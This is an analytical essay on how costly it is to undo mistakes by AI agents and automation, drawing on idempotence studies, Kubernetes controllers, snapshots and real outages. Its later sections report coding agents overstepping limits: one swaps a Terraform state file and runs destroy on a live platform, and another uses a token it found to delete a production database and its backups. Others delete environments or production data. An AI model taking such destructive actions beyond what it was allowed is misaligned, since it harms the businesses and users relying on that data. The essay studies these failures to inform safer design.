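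Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request means the same thing as a logged one, the agent would receive the recorded reply. If the two differ in substance, for example in the recipient, the system would block the new request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

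A restore can also give an agent back a single-use approval that it has already used. In the same experiments, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. As with payment keys, this worked because the list was stored outside the state that the restore rewound.

Some duplicates aren't caused by the language model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) replaced the model with fixed programs to test five frameworks for running agents. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint won't run completed work again, but Khan found that it did. LangGraph kept completed work when a run paused for a person's answer, but repeated some of it after the operating system killed the process. Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows are told that earlier work may run again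 and that they have to make it safe to repeat.

Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once, with a single approval for one action. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the action. A check in shared storage fixed this by letting one process through and refusing the others. Khan had not yet published the test code, so outsiders could not easily repeat the tests. He also makes no claim about how common these failures are in real use. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't assume a framework will prevent repeated actions just because it saves the agent's progress.

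### Tests of scripts meant to be repeatable

Configuration scripts provide better evidence on how often supposedly idempotent operations really are idempotent. These scripts install and set up software on servers, and operators run them repeatedly to correct anything that has changed. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) tested 161 publicly available "cookbooks", which are packages of scripts for Chef, a widely used configuration tool. They tested several versions of some cookbooks, for 298 versions in all.

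Their program ran each script in a fresh, isolated copy of a system, stopped after a chosen task and restarted from the first one. It recorded the system's state before and after every task. A task failed the test if, after succeeding once, it later returned an error or made a conflicting change. In 3,671 test cases, 263 of the 4,112 tasks failed, or about 6%. A single failing task can make a whole script unsafe to repeat, and 92 of the 298 cookbooks, or 31%, contained at least one.

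These figures don't estimate the failure rate of all Chef scripts, because Hummer and colleagues favoured popular cookbooks, wanted a mix that included many hand-written commands, and counted different versions of the same cookbook separately. Some failures were also harmless. On every run of one cookbook, a task set the time zone to "UTC" and the next task changed it to "Etc/UTC", another name for the same zone.

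A bug in a cookbook for the web server Tomcat was more serious. Task 16 copied configuration files as the user "tomcat", and task 21 rewrote one of those files as the administrator. If the script stopped right after task 21 or 22 and started again, task 16 no longer had permission to write to the file. Only 2 of the 23 test cases for this cookbook exposed the problem, and a developer would not have noticed it by running the finished script twice.

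Developers fixed many of these faults. Among the 20 most popular cookbooks, six had non-idempotent tasks in at least one tested version. In the latest version, four of the six had none, the fifth had one, down from three, and the sixth still had two.

Chef's built-in operations are designed to be idempotent, but a sequence of them may not be. *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar, 2016) shows this with a system whose whole state is one integer. The first operation sets positive numbers to 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The second removes any minus sign. Each is idempotent, but running them in order turns −1 into 1, and running them again turns 1 into 0.

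Hanappi and colleagues then tested 101 script packages for Puppet, a competitor of Chef, and found five previously unknown faults. One was in a popular package for installing the application server GlassFish. If the installation broke off just after unpacking its files, the next attempt stopped at the same step, because the unpacking program needed confirmation to overwrite the existing files and nobody was there to give it. The difference between 92 cookbooks in 298 and five faults in 101 packages doesn't show that scripts improved, because the two studies tested different tools and selected scripts differently.

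Repeating commands can also disrupt a system temporarily, even if it ends in the correct state. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, gives an example in which an agent sets up a router to exchange routes with its neighbour. One command switches off this exchange on every connection, and the next switches it back on for the connection that needs it. Running the commands again produces the same final configuration, but the routers may briefly lose contact. A test that checks only the final configuration would not detect this.

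### Repeating a step with corrected input

Making the online shop's first step idempotent would still leave nine later steps to repair, but how those steps are built affects how many units each repair takes. Step 10 enters the expected income in the accounts. If it adds a new entry each time, the agent has to remove the wrong entry and then make the right one, which takes 2 units. If it replaces the existing entry, the agent only has to run it again, which takes 1. The total for correcting the prices would be 1 + 18 = 19 units if all nine steps added new entries, but would stay at 10 if they all replaced existing ones.

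That saving depends on the rule C(x)C(y) = C(x), which is stronger than idempotence. Hummer and colleagues quote a Chef script that installs the programming language PHP only if the server doesn't already have it. The script is safe to repeat, but if an agent has installed the wrong version, running the script with the right version number does nothing. Idempotency keys have a similar limit, because a corrected payment needs a new key and someone still has to get the first payment back.

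Idempotence keeps accidental repeats from adding to the cost of undoing. But that cost stays superadditive even if every step replaces its old result, because all nine dependent steps still have to be corrected. Step 9 can't replace its old result, since the corrected quotes would arrive in the customers' inboxes next to the wrong ones.

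## Does declaring the desired state remove the need to unwind each step?

Since setting a value destroys the old one, Burgess and Couch preferred to reapply the current policy rather than try to restore the earlier state. Declarative environments extend that idea to whole systems. The owner declares the end state, and a program called a controller changes the system to match it. Anyone who has saved last week's declaration can give it to the controller again without having to reverse the steps taken since.

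### The reconciliation loop

Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running programs across many machines, works this way. Each of its controllers looks after one part of the system and repeats the same loop:

1. It reads the declaration, for example "three copies of this program".
2. It observes the actual state and finds, say, two copies running.
3. It compares the two.
4. If they differ, it takes a step to close the gap, such as starting another copy.
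5. It starts again whenever the declaration or the system changes.

*Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop for ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate. When the owner changes the number of copies from 2 to 3, the controller requests another from Kubernetes, which creates a pod (the unit in which it runs programs) and a storage volume. If a machine failure later destroys a copy, the same loop can replace it without a new instruction.

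Terraform, a tool for creating networks, databases and other cloud resources, goes through the loop only when someone runs it. The owner describes the resources in text files, and Terraform records which real resources it manages in a state file. The command "plan" lists the differences between the description and the real resources, "apply" changes the resources to match the description, and "destroy" deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

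A controller doesn't need to know how the system reached its present state. According to *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), programmers expect a controller to move the system from any current state towards any declared one, even if it missed some changes in between. This is why reconciliation looks promising as a way to undo an agent's work.

### Going back directly

Let c(A, B) be the cost of taking a system from state A to state B, and suppose an agent's n steps take the system from S₀ through S₁ and so on to Sₙ. Undoing the steps one at a time, latest first, costs c(Sₙ, Sₙ₋₁) + … + c(S₁, S₀), the sum of their immediate undo costs. If a controller instead returns the system directly to the earlier declared state, the cost is c(Sₙ, S₀). When the controller takes the lowest-cost route, this can't exceed the sum, because undoing the steps one at a time is one of the possible routes.

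For example, if an agent changes the number of servers from 3 to 5, then to 4, to 8 and back to 4, reversing each step would mean adding or removing 11 servers in total, while going directly from 4 to 3 means removing one. An agent that makes 500 changes to the same 20 settings leaves at most 20 differences to correct, whereas the rollback method would undo all 500.

That is a strong argument, and it holds for returning a whole system to an earlier state. But the shop's owner wants to correct the prices and keep everything else. For that, somebody has to write a new declaration that matches the present one with the early mistake removed.

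How much work this takes depends on how the agent wrote the later declarations. If the product pages refer to the price table, one edit is enough and the controller updates the pages. But if the agent calculated a free-delivery threshold from the wrong prices and declared it as a plain number, the controller will keep enforcing that number and will undo a repair that an employee makes directly on the live site.

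### State that nobody declared

Gu and colleagues model an operation as a pair (S, D), where S is the current state and D the declaration. The operation succeeds if the system ends in a state that satisfies D. They note that D often specifies only a small part of the system, so many states can satisfy it. Reapplying an earlier declaration therefore may not restore the earlier state.

*Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) describes the same gap in the tools of its day. A typical organisation automatically managed a few hundred files or fewer on each machine, so two machines could satisfy the same declaration and still differ in thousands of other files. Nobody could tell whether those differences would matter, because nobody knew which files future changes would depend on. Even the comments in a settings file might matter. Deleting them has no immediate effect on the machine, but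 two years later an administrator may need them to understand why the settings were chosen.

The most important undeclared state is usually data. An owner can declare that a database should exist, how large it should be and who may connect to it, but the declaration doesn't contain the data itself, such as customers' orders. If an agent deletes the database from the declaration and someone puts it back, the controller creates an empty database, which satisfies the declaration even though the orders are missing.

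The costs c(A, B) and c(B, A) above can be very different. Deleting a database takes one command, but restoring it may be impossible without a copy of the data. The inequality still holds, but it helps little here because the immediate undo cost of the deletion was already enormous. Even reducing the number of servers can destroy data. Gu (2026) points out in *Reliable Cloud System Management* that before a controller shuts down a server running Solr, a search system, it has to move that server's data elsewhere. Several controllers in his study skipped preparations of this kind, and some lost data as a result.

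### Declarations that depend on each other

Gu gives an example from TiDB, a distributed database. A TiDB cluster that includes a component called TiFlash needs a setting called "placement rules" switched on. Suppose an agent switches the rules on at step 2 and adds TiFlash at step 7. If the owner later decides step 2 was a mistake and reverts only that step, the declaration specifies a combination that doesn't work. She can keep the rules, remove TiFlash as well, or find another way to do what TiFlash was doing.

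Restoring the whole declaration from before step 2 would avoid this conflict by removing both settings. The conflict arises only with selective undo. Declaring the state makes each repair easier, since it may be a single edited line, but selective undo still requires |S| + |D(S)| repairs, the same number as in the shop.

Tools can catch some of these dependencies before they do harm. If someone deletes a resource from the Terraform files while another resource still refers to it by name, Terraform reports an error before it changes anything. It can't catch a dependency that the files don't mention. Gu's analysis suggests that such hidden dependencies cause many failures. Of 14 failures in which controllers had configured a system inconsistently, 11 involved settings that had to agree across different servers or components, and the other three involved several settings in one file.

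### Does the order of changes matter?

Administrators were already arguing in 2002 about whether describing the end state is enough. Traugott and Brown distinguish three ways of running many machines. Under divergence, the machines drift apart as people make changes by hand. Under convergence, a tool such as Burgess's CFEngine repeatedly corrects selected files until they match a declaration. Under congruence, every machine matches a complete description of its disk, apart from user data, and administrators achieve this by applying the same changes in the same order everywhere.

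Traugott and Brown argue for a fixed order because an administration tool runs on the machine it is changing. One update may replace a software library that the tool needs to install the next update. Both updates then succeed in one order, but in the other the tool breaks halfway. Since users can create such circular dependencies without noticing, the only way to know what a sequence will do is to test it. The result holds only for the conditions tested, so the live machines must receive the changes in the same order as the test. Traugott and Brown therefore predict that a fixed order is also the cheapest way to keep two machines identical.

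They offer no measured costs for that prediction. It rests on theory and on Traugott's experience, which began with 300 machines at a bank. Traugott had also helped write ISconf, the tool they recommend. Their test for congruence is still useful for undo. They ask how an organisation would rebuild its oldest and most complicated machine, and whether it could replay years of administrative work in an hour, unattended. But undoing an early change by leaving it out of the replay produces an untested sequence, so by their own argument the organisation would have to retest everything after that change.

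Burgess replies for the convergence school in *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, slides for a talk to system administrators. He lists "ordered sequential control" as the first myth of his field and "determinism & rollback" as the second. He objects that an ordered sequence is fragile because it depends on the starting state, when the owner cares about the end state. If someone changes a machine by hand after step 40, step 41 starts from a state that its author did not expect. A convergent tool compares the machine with the goal and corrects any differences.

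Traugott and Brown concede part of this. They consider convergence much cheaper and more reliable than divergence. They also consider it better than congruence at repairing unexpected changes, because an organisation using congruence has to detect the deviation separately and then rebuild the machine. And they accept that order doesn't matter if every machine starts from a known baseline and the changes don't interact. The disagreement is about how often changes interact in practice.

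Gu's evidence from 2026 supports Traugott and Brown on that point. He examined 58 failures in which a controller broke a rule for operating the system it managed, and 18 of them (31%) came from doing things in the wrong order. In 12 of the 18, the controller enforced no order where one was needed. For example, one controller started a MongoDB backup before an update to the backup settings had finished, so the backup ran with the old settings. In the other six, the controller enforced the wrong order. One PostgreSQL controller started a follower before its leader, and the follower waited for the leader to appear while the controller waited for the follower to be ready.

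Declaring the end state means the owner doesn't have to work out the order in which to undo the steps. The controller's programmers have to work it out instead, for every starting state the system might be in.

### Controllers that cannot get back

Gu, Sun and colleagues built Acto to test whether controllers reach the declared state regardless of the system's history. Acto generates a series of declarations. After each one, it waits for the system to settle, which took between one second and ten minutes, and checks the result. It also compares this result with the one the same declaration produces on a fresh system. The two should match if the controller ignores history as it should. After an error, Acto restores the previous declaration and checks whether the system returns to its previous state.

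They applied it to eleven popular Kubernetes operators, which are controllers each written for one particular system, and found 56 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 42 and fixed 30 by the time of publication. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2024) later put the total at more than 80.

Ten of the original 56 bugs, spread over eight of the eleven controllers, prevented recovery even if the controller was restarted or given a new declaration. As a sensible precaution, many of these controllers started a new operation only when the system was stable. Suppose a mistaken declaration requires a program to run on a kind of machine that the cluster doesn't have. The program never starts, so the system never becomes stable. When the owner restores the old declaration, the controller won't act on it until the system is stable, so the system stays stuck. Developers confirmed one such bug but couldn't easily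 fix it, because from the current state alone the controller can't distinguish a program that will never start from one that is slow to start.

Acto also generated 630 mistaken declarations, each involving a different setting, that put a system into an error state. In more than 35% of these cases, restoring the previous declaration did not repair the system. Returning to an earlier declaration is therefore not a safe default, though this figure doesn't measure how often it would fail to reverse an agent's mistakes, because Acto is designed to create declarations that cause trouble.

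These failures don't by themselves make undo costs superadditive. A controller that gets stuck after one bad declaration is just as stuck if the owner notices immediately, so the failure raises the immediate undo cost. The length of the run matters indirectly, because an agent that makes many changes takes the system through many states that nobody has tested. Most of the bugs Acto found didn't appear when an operation started from a fresh system, which is the case developers had mostly tested.

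Gu's 2026 dissertation, which counts AI agents among the users who may declare desired states, adds evidence from ordinary use. He collected 412 reported failures of 13 controllers and traced 215 of them to how the controller interacted with something outside itself, most often the system it was managing. 108 of these failures shut the managed system down completely. He drew the cases from solved problem reports with a known cause, which favours visible failures, so they don't show how often controllers fail.

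One controller in that collection restarted a Kafka messaging system every two minutes because it misread a setting that was already correct. The owner had declared a time limit of 1000, and Kafka reported it as "1000", in quotation marks. The controller treated the number and the text as different values, so it kept rewriting the setting and restarting Kafka. Gu then built OAT, a testing tool that also disrupts the managed system during an operation, and it found 86 new bugs in six mature controllers.

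### Proving that a controller will arrive

Testing can't cover every state, so Sun, Ma and colleagues tried to prove that a controller works. They call the property they want eventually stable reconciliation, and write it in temporal logic, where □ means "from now on, always" and ◇ means "at some point". For every declaration d:

□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

If the declaration stays d from any moment on, the system will eventually match d and keep matching it. This property rules out, for example, a fault in a controller for ZooKeeper. The controller had to create a network service, then a configuration and then the servers. If it crashed between the first two steps, it found the service on restarting, acted as if the configuration existed too, and never created the configuration.

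Sun and colleagues wrote three controllers and proved that each has this property, using 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for each line of code. This answers the objection that controllers are too complicated to trust. A proof of this kind would rule out a controller that stays stuck after its owner restores a valid declaration.

The guarantee is narrower than an owner might expect. It sets no limit on how long the system will take to match the declaration. It assumes that faults such as crashes eventually stop, because no controller can finish if it keeps crashing forever. It also requires the declaration to stop changing. Sun and colleagues expect a verified controller to succeed whenever a declaration stays the same for long enough, but an agent that revises its declaration every few seconds may never give the controller that long. Finally, the system only has to match what the declaration describes,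 so the guarantee still holds if a database comes back empty.

The guarantee is still conditional in work from 2026. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a faster version of part of Kubernetes, includes a formal check that the system reaches the declared number of pods, assuming its components are connected often and long enough to complete a round of messages. *Garen* (2026) deals with controllers that act on out-of-date information or stop halfway through a change. It makes each round of reconciliation atomic, so the round takes effect completely or not at all, and detects conflicts with other changes. In case studies, it resolved 18 consistency bugs that developers had left open, while adding less than 3% to response times.

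### An old plan at Amazon

Out-of-date information caused a much larger failure in October 2025. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes what happened. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs reach it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS declares what the directory should contain in a plan, which lists the load balancers (machines that distribute incoming requests) for each name. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply them.

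Late on 19 October, two Enactors in the region of Northern Virginia got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and began to apply it name by name. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor applied one of the newest to every name and began to delete plans that were much older.
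3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, and every address under the name disappeared with it.

The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying further plans. The automation meant to correct the directory could not correct an empty entry, so AWS had to do it by hand.

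Programs became unable to find DynamoDB at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the directory by 2:25 AM. Problems continued after that because the service that manages AWS's physical servers uses DynamoDB to renew a lease on each one. Leases had been running out since the failure began, and AWS can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

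When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewing that they expired again before the work was finished, and each failure queued another attempt. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, and all the leases were in place by 5:28 AM. By then a backlog of network settings was making healthy machines fail their health checks, so automated systems took working capacity out of service. The disruption ended at 2:20 PM, though some data warehouses were unavailable until the next morning.

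Correcting the declared state took about two and a half hours, and dealing with the consequences of the error took about twelve more. If an engineer had put the addresses back within a minute, probably few leases would have expired. Undoing the error later took much more work than undoing it immediately would have, because other systems had drifted while the entry was empty and restoring the entry did not repair them. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

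### A course platform deleted by Terraform

In February 2026 a coding agent deleted a live website with a Terraform command that worked as designed. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had declared the whole course platform in Terraform, including the web application, its database, the containers it ran in and its DNS records, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

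Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He put it in the same Terraform project as the first to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two apart. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

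He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder and, without his noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then decided that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran the destroy command. The old state file listed the live platform, so Terraform deleted the platform.

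Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev's account suggests that this mistake explains only the duplicates. While the state file was missing, Terraform had no record of the live platform, so the destroy command would have left it alone. The command became dangerous when the state file, which correctly recorded the old system, was restored during a cleanup meant for other resources.

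The deletion removed the network, the servers and the database, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. The automatic backups Grigorev had counted on were also gone. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account. The copy, which included a table with 1,943,200 rows, was restored exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

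Reconciliation worked well for the infrastructure other than the database. Grigorev began rebuilding it from its declaration while AWS was still looking for the data, and he reports that this went relatively quickly. He also simplified it by merging several load balancers into one. Terraform could create only an empty replacement for the database, and he writes that the records of the older courses would have been lost for good without the copy that AWS found.

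Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands and for relying on backups he hadn't fully tested. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He no longer lets the agent run any Terraform command, and he reads each plan and carries it out himself.

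## Do snapshots and replaceable servers keep undo cheap?

Grigorev recreated his servers by declaring them again and restored his database from a copy that AWS found. Replacing a server or restoring a saved copy discards whatever state the agent left behind, so nobody has to reverse the agent's steps or know what they were and in what order they happened.

### Replacing the servers

Operators who use immutable infrastructure never alter a running server. They build an image, a file that holds the operating system, the programs and their settings, and start servers from it. To change anything, they build a new image, start new servers from it and shut down the old ones. If an agent has edited files on a server, one replacement removes all the edits, whether there are one or forty.

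Blue-green deployment does this for a whole service. The operator keeps two copies of the service, blue and green. While customers use blue, the operator installs and tests a new version on green, then redirects customers' requests to green. If the new version is faulty, the operator sends the requests back to blue, which is still running. This takes a single redirect, however many changes the operator made to green, but it works only until the operator reuses blue for the next version.

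### Restoring the disk

Copy-on-write snapshots offer a similar shortcut for stored data. A disk holds data in small blocks, and a snapshot records which blocks make up the disk at that moment without copying them. When a program later changes a block, the storage system writes the new version elsewhere and leaves the old one in place. To restore the snapshot, the system goes back to the old list of blocks. The cloud hosting company Railway makes its database backups this way and charges only for the data unique to each snapshot, according to its customer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*.

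A restore therefore takes about the same effort after ten actions as after ten thousand, but it discards the good work done since the snapshot. Let R be the effort of the restore and k the number of steps since the snapshot that the owner wants to keep. If redoing a step takes 1 unit of effort, the undo takes R + k in total. This total grows with the length of the run because k grows while R stays fixed.

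In the online shop, restoring a snapshot from just before step 1 takes 1 unit, and redoing the nine later steps brings the total to 10. That is less than the 19 units for undoing and redoing the steps one at a time, but the same as repairing the nine dependent steps directly. If only two of the nine had used the wrong prices, direct repair would take 3 units and the restore would still take 10, because restoring a snapshot discards every later step, including those that don't depend on step 1.

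Taking snapshots more often reduces the good work lost from before a mistake, but restoring one still discards all the work done after it. Restoring an older snapshot is no harder, but snapshots expire, so the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work from before it can be lost. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. With all three schedules on, an owner who finds a mistake after two days loses at most a day of good work from before it. After three weeks the loss can reach a week, and after four months no scheduled backup from before the mistake is left.

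### What three ways of recovering a file preserved

Waghmare and Sufi tested this trade-off in 48 file trials, in which a second writer sometimes changed a file after an agent's edit. They tried restoring the whole file from a saved copy, restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, and doing a three-way merge of the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. They ran every combination in the table on four versions of a text file that differed in their characters and line endings.

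| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Original text restored, later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Original text restored, later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

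All four versions of the file gave the same results. In the remaining 12 trials the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

Waghmare and Sufi then tried six tools for Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, and SQLite, a small database program. They ran 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test text. Git stores history as a series of commits, and its usual undo command goes back one commit from the latest. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had committed after the agent, the same command removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. Checking which commit was the latest prevented this, but then nothing was undone. The command also failed when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, because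 it restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge.

In one of the SQLite trials, the tool created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the new row. A simple test that compared only the original and final states would have counted this as a successful recovery. Undoing a changed value worked better, because the researchers had saved the old value of that one row and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. Changes to other rows survived, and if someone had changed the same row again, the undo kept the newer value.

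Even closing a browser tab was harder to undo in some cases than in others. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text from an editor with formatting. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browsers themselves may not have caused the difference.

Waghmare and Sufi chose all these scenarios to check particular claims about recovery, and the variants of each test are too similar to count as independent evidence. The second writer always finished before recovery began, so the trials don't cover two writers working at once. They also don't cover crashes or lost permissions.

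### Rewinding the agent as well as its files

An agent has a second kind of state, its context, which is the text the language model reads before each decision. It contains the instructions, the model's earlier replies and the tool results. Restoring only the files leaves a context that describes work that no longer exists, while restoring only the context leaves changes in the files that the context doesn't record.

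Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both together:

1. After every model reply and every tool call, the system saves the agent's working folder in a separate Git repository and records the model's input and output.
2. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints and picks one.
3. It writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
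4. The system restores the folder and the context to that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the model continue. It takes all earlier replies and tool results from the log, so none of that work runs again.

They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed, and a run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. They compared it with three other strategies. In the first, the agent carried on from where it was. In the second, it started over with notes on its earlier failures and fresh files. In the third, it carried on, but a second model blocked actions it judged unsafe. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, for two OpenAI models.

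| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and produce a catalogue of image files without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. One that started over got the files back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task. This is the most favourable case for a snapshot, because the good work came before the mistake and the agent noticed the mistake soon after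 making it.

Restoring only the context or only the files gave much worse results. GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks when the system rewound the context but not the files, which was fewer than with no rewinding. It completed 65.9% when the system rewound only the files. Without the note, it completed 51.2%, probably because it then repeated its mistake.

These large gains come from tasks that suit the method. The tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and an automatic checker repeatedly alerts the agent that something is wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, the improvement over carrying on was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When Zhuang and colleagues started from 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding led to success in 30%, compared with 8% for carrying on.

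The AgentRewind paper doesn't report how much time, storage or extra model use the checkpoints required. The only overhead it gives is the 150 to 300 lines of code needed to fit the system to each of three agent programs. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so a rewind doesn't undo requests sent over a network, changes in outside services or the state of programs running elsewhere.

Commercial products have a similar boundary. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announces disposable virtual machines for coding agents. A customer can save a checkpoint of the agent's files, fork a machine to try several approaches in parallel, and then destroy it. The customer can also connect the machine to existing databases, where the agent's changes remain after the machine is destroyed.

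### Why databases are harder to replace

A server image, like a declaration, doesn't contain customers' orders. The blue and green copies of a service usually share one database so that orders survive the switch. Going back to blue brings back the old program but keeps the current data. That is normally what the owner wants, unless the new version changed how the database stores its data.

Suppose an agent releases a new version of the shop that replaces a single address field with separate fields for street, city and postcode, and deletes the old field. Three hundred orders arrive before anyone notices that the new version miscalculates taxes. If the owner switches back to the old blue version, it looks for an address field that no longer exists. Restoring the database from before the release would bring the field back but lose the 300 orders. To keep them, someone has to write a program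 that joins the new fields back into one. If the release had only changed the colour of a button, the owner could easily have reversed it after any number of orders.

Programmers can avoid this by splitting the change in two. They first add the new fields and have the program fill both the old and new ones. They delete the old fields weeks later, once nobody expects to go back. The old version of the program still works until then. This method requires extra code and waiting, and it only postpones the irreversible step.

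Railway's guide also recommends point-in-time recovery for bad format changes. Railway continuously archives the database's log of changes. The owner picks a moment, say one minute before the release, and Railway builds a second database with the data as it was then, while the live one keeps taking orders. The owner can switch to the second database and lose the orders placed after that moment, or copy selected rows from it into the live one. This is the same choice as in the file trials, except that someone may have to decide which of thousands of rows to copy.

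### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a Railway customer, tested these arrangements by accident in April 2026. Its software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental companies. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. When Jer Crane, the founder, later asked why, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that such a self-diagnosis isn't wholly reliable. The agent had found an access token on the user's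 machine and used it to send Railway one command. The whole episode took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so the command deleted those too. Crane says in his post, copied on Readwise, that he had created the token for routine work on internet domains and didn't know it could delete production volumes.

Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the damage didn't come from a long delay. It was already hard to undo by then, because the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Some rental companies couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect their cars.

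The evidence suggests that PocketOS got all its data back, days after early reports that three months' worth was lost for good. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane says that Railway had recovered the data. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab states in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, and nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked it.

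Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case it loses a data centre. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data. Either way, PocketOS depended on a copy that neither the agent nor Crane could reach. The company had meanwhile resumed work from the three-month-old backup, so it presumably still had to combine the recovered data with several days of newer records.

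### Deleting and recreating at AWS

In December 2025 an AI coding agent at AWS reportedly deleted an environment to recreate it. Landymore describes the result as an outage caused by Amazon's own coding tool. Amazon instead blamed human error in setting access rights, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool.

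In immutable infrastructure, the standard fix for something faulty is to delete it and build it again. This is harmless if the environment holds nothing unique and nobody needs it during the rebuild. An agent that has learned this habit from replaceable servers can apply it to something that isn't replaceable. Amazon's explanation and the reported one disagree about who was at fault, but under both, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

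### Copies the agent can't destroy

A failure domain is a group of things that one failure can destroy together. Live data and its backups need to be in separate failure domains, which is harder to arrange when an agent has broad permissions. A backup in another building is safe from a fire where the live data is stored, but an agent whose token covers both buildings can delete both copies.

Railway's guide warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advises customers to export copies regularly to separate storage. This storage costs $0.015 per gigabyte a month, so thirty copies of 100 gigabytes each would cost $45 a month. However, the guide's example creates the storage in the same project as the database, so an agent with full rights over the project might be able to delete both. Storing the copies with another provider, under a separate password, would be safer.

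A separate copy is useful only if it can be restored. In January 2017 GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost its production database while an engineer was trying to repair a standby database. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts how GitLab then discovered that several of its backup systems didn't work. The company recovered using a snapshot made six hours earlier for a test environment. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, acting as an agent, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

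Railway recommends a regular drill in which the owner restores a copy into an empty database, compares its row count with production's, and records how long the restore took and how old the copy was. The restore time directly measures R, and the copy's age directly measures how much recent work a restore would lose.

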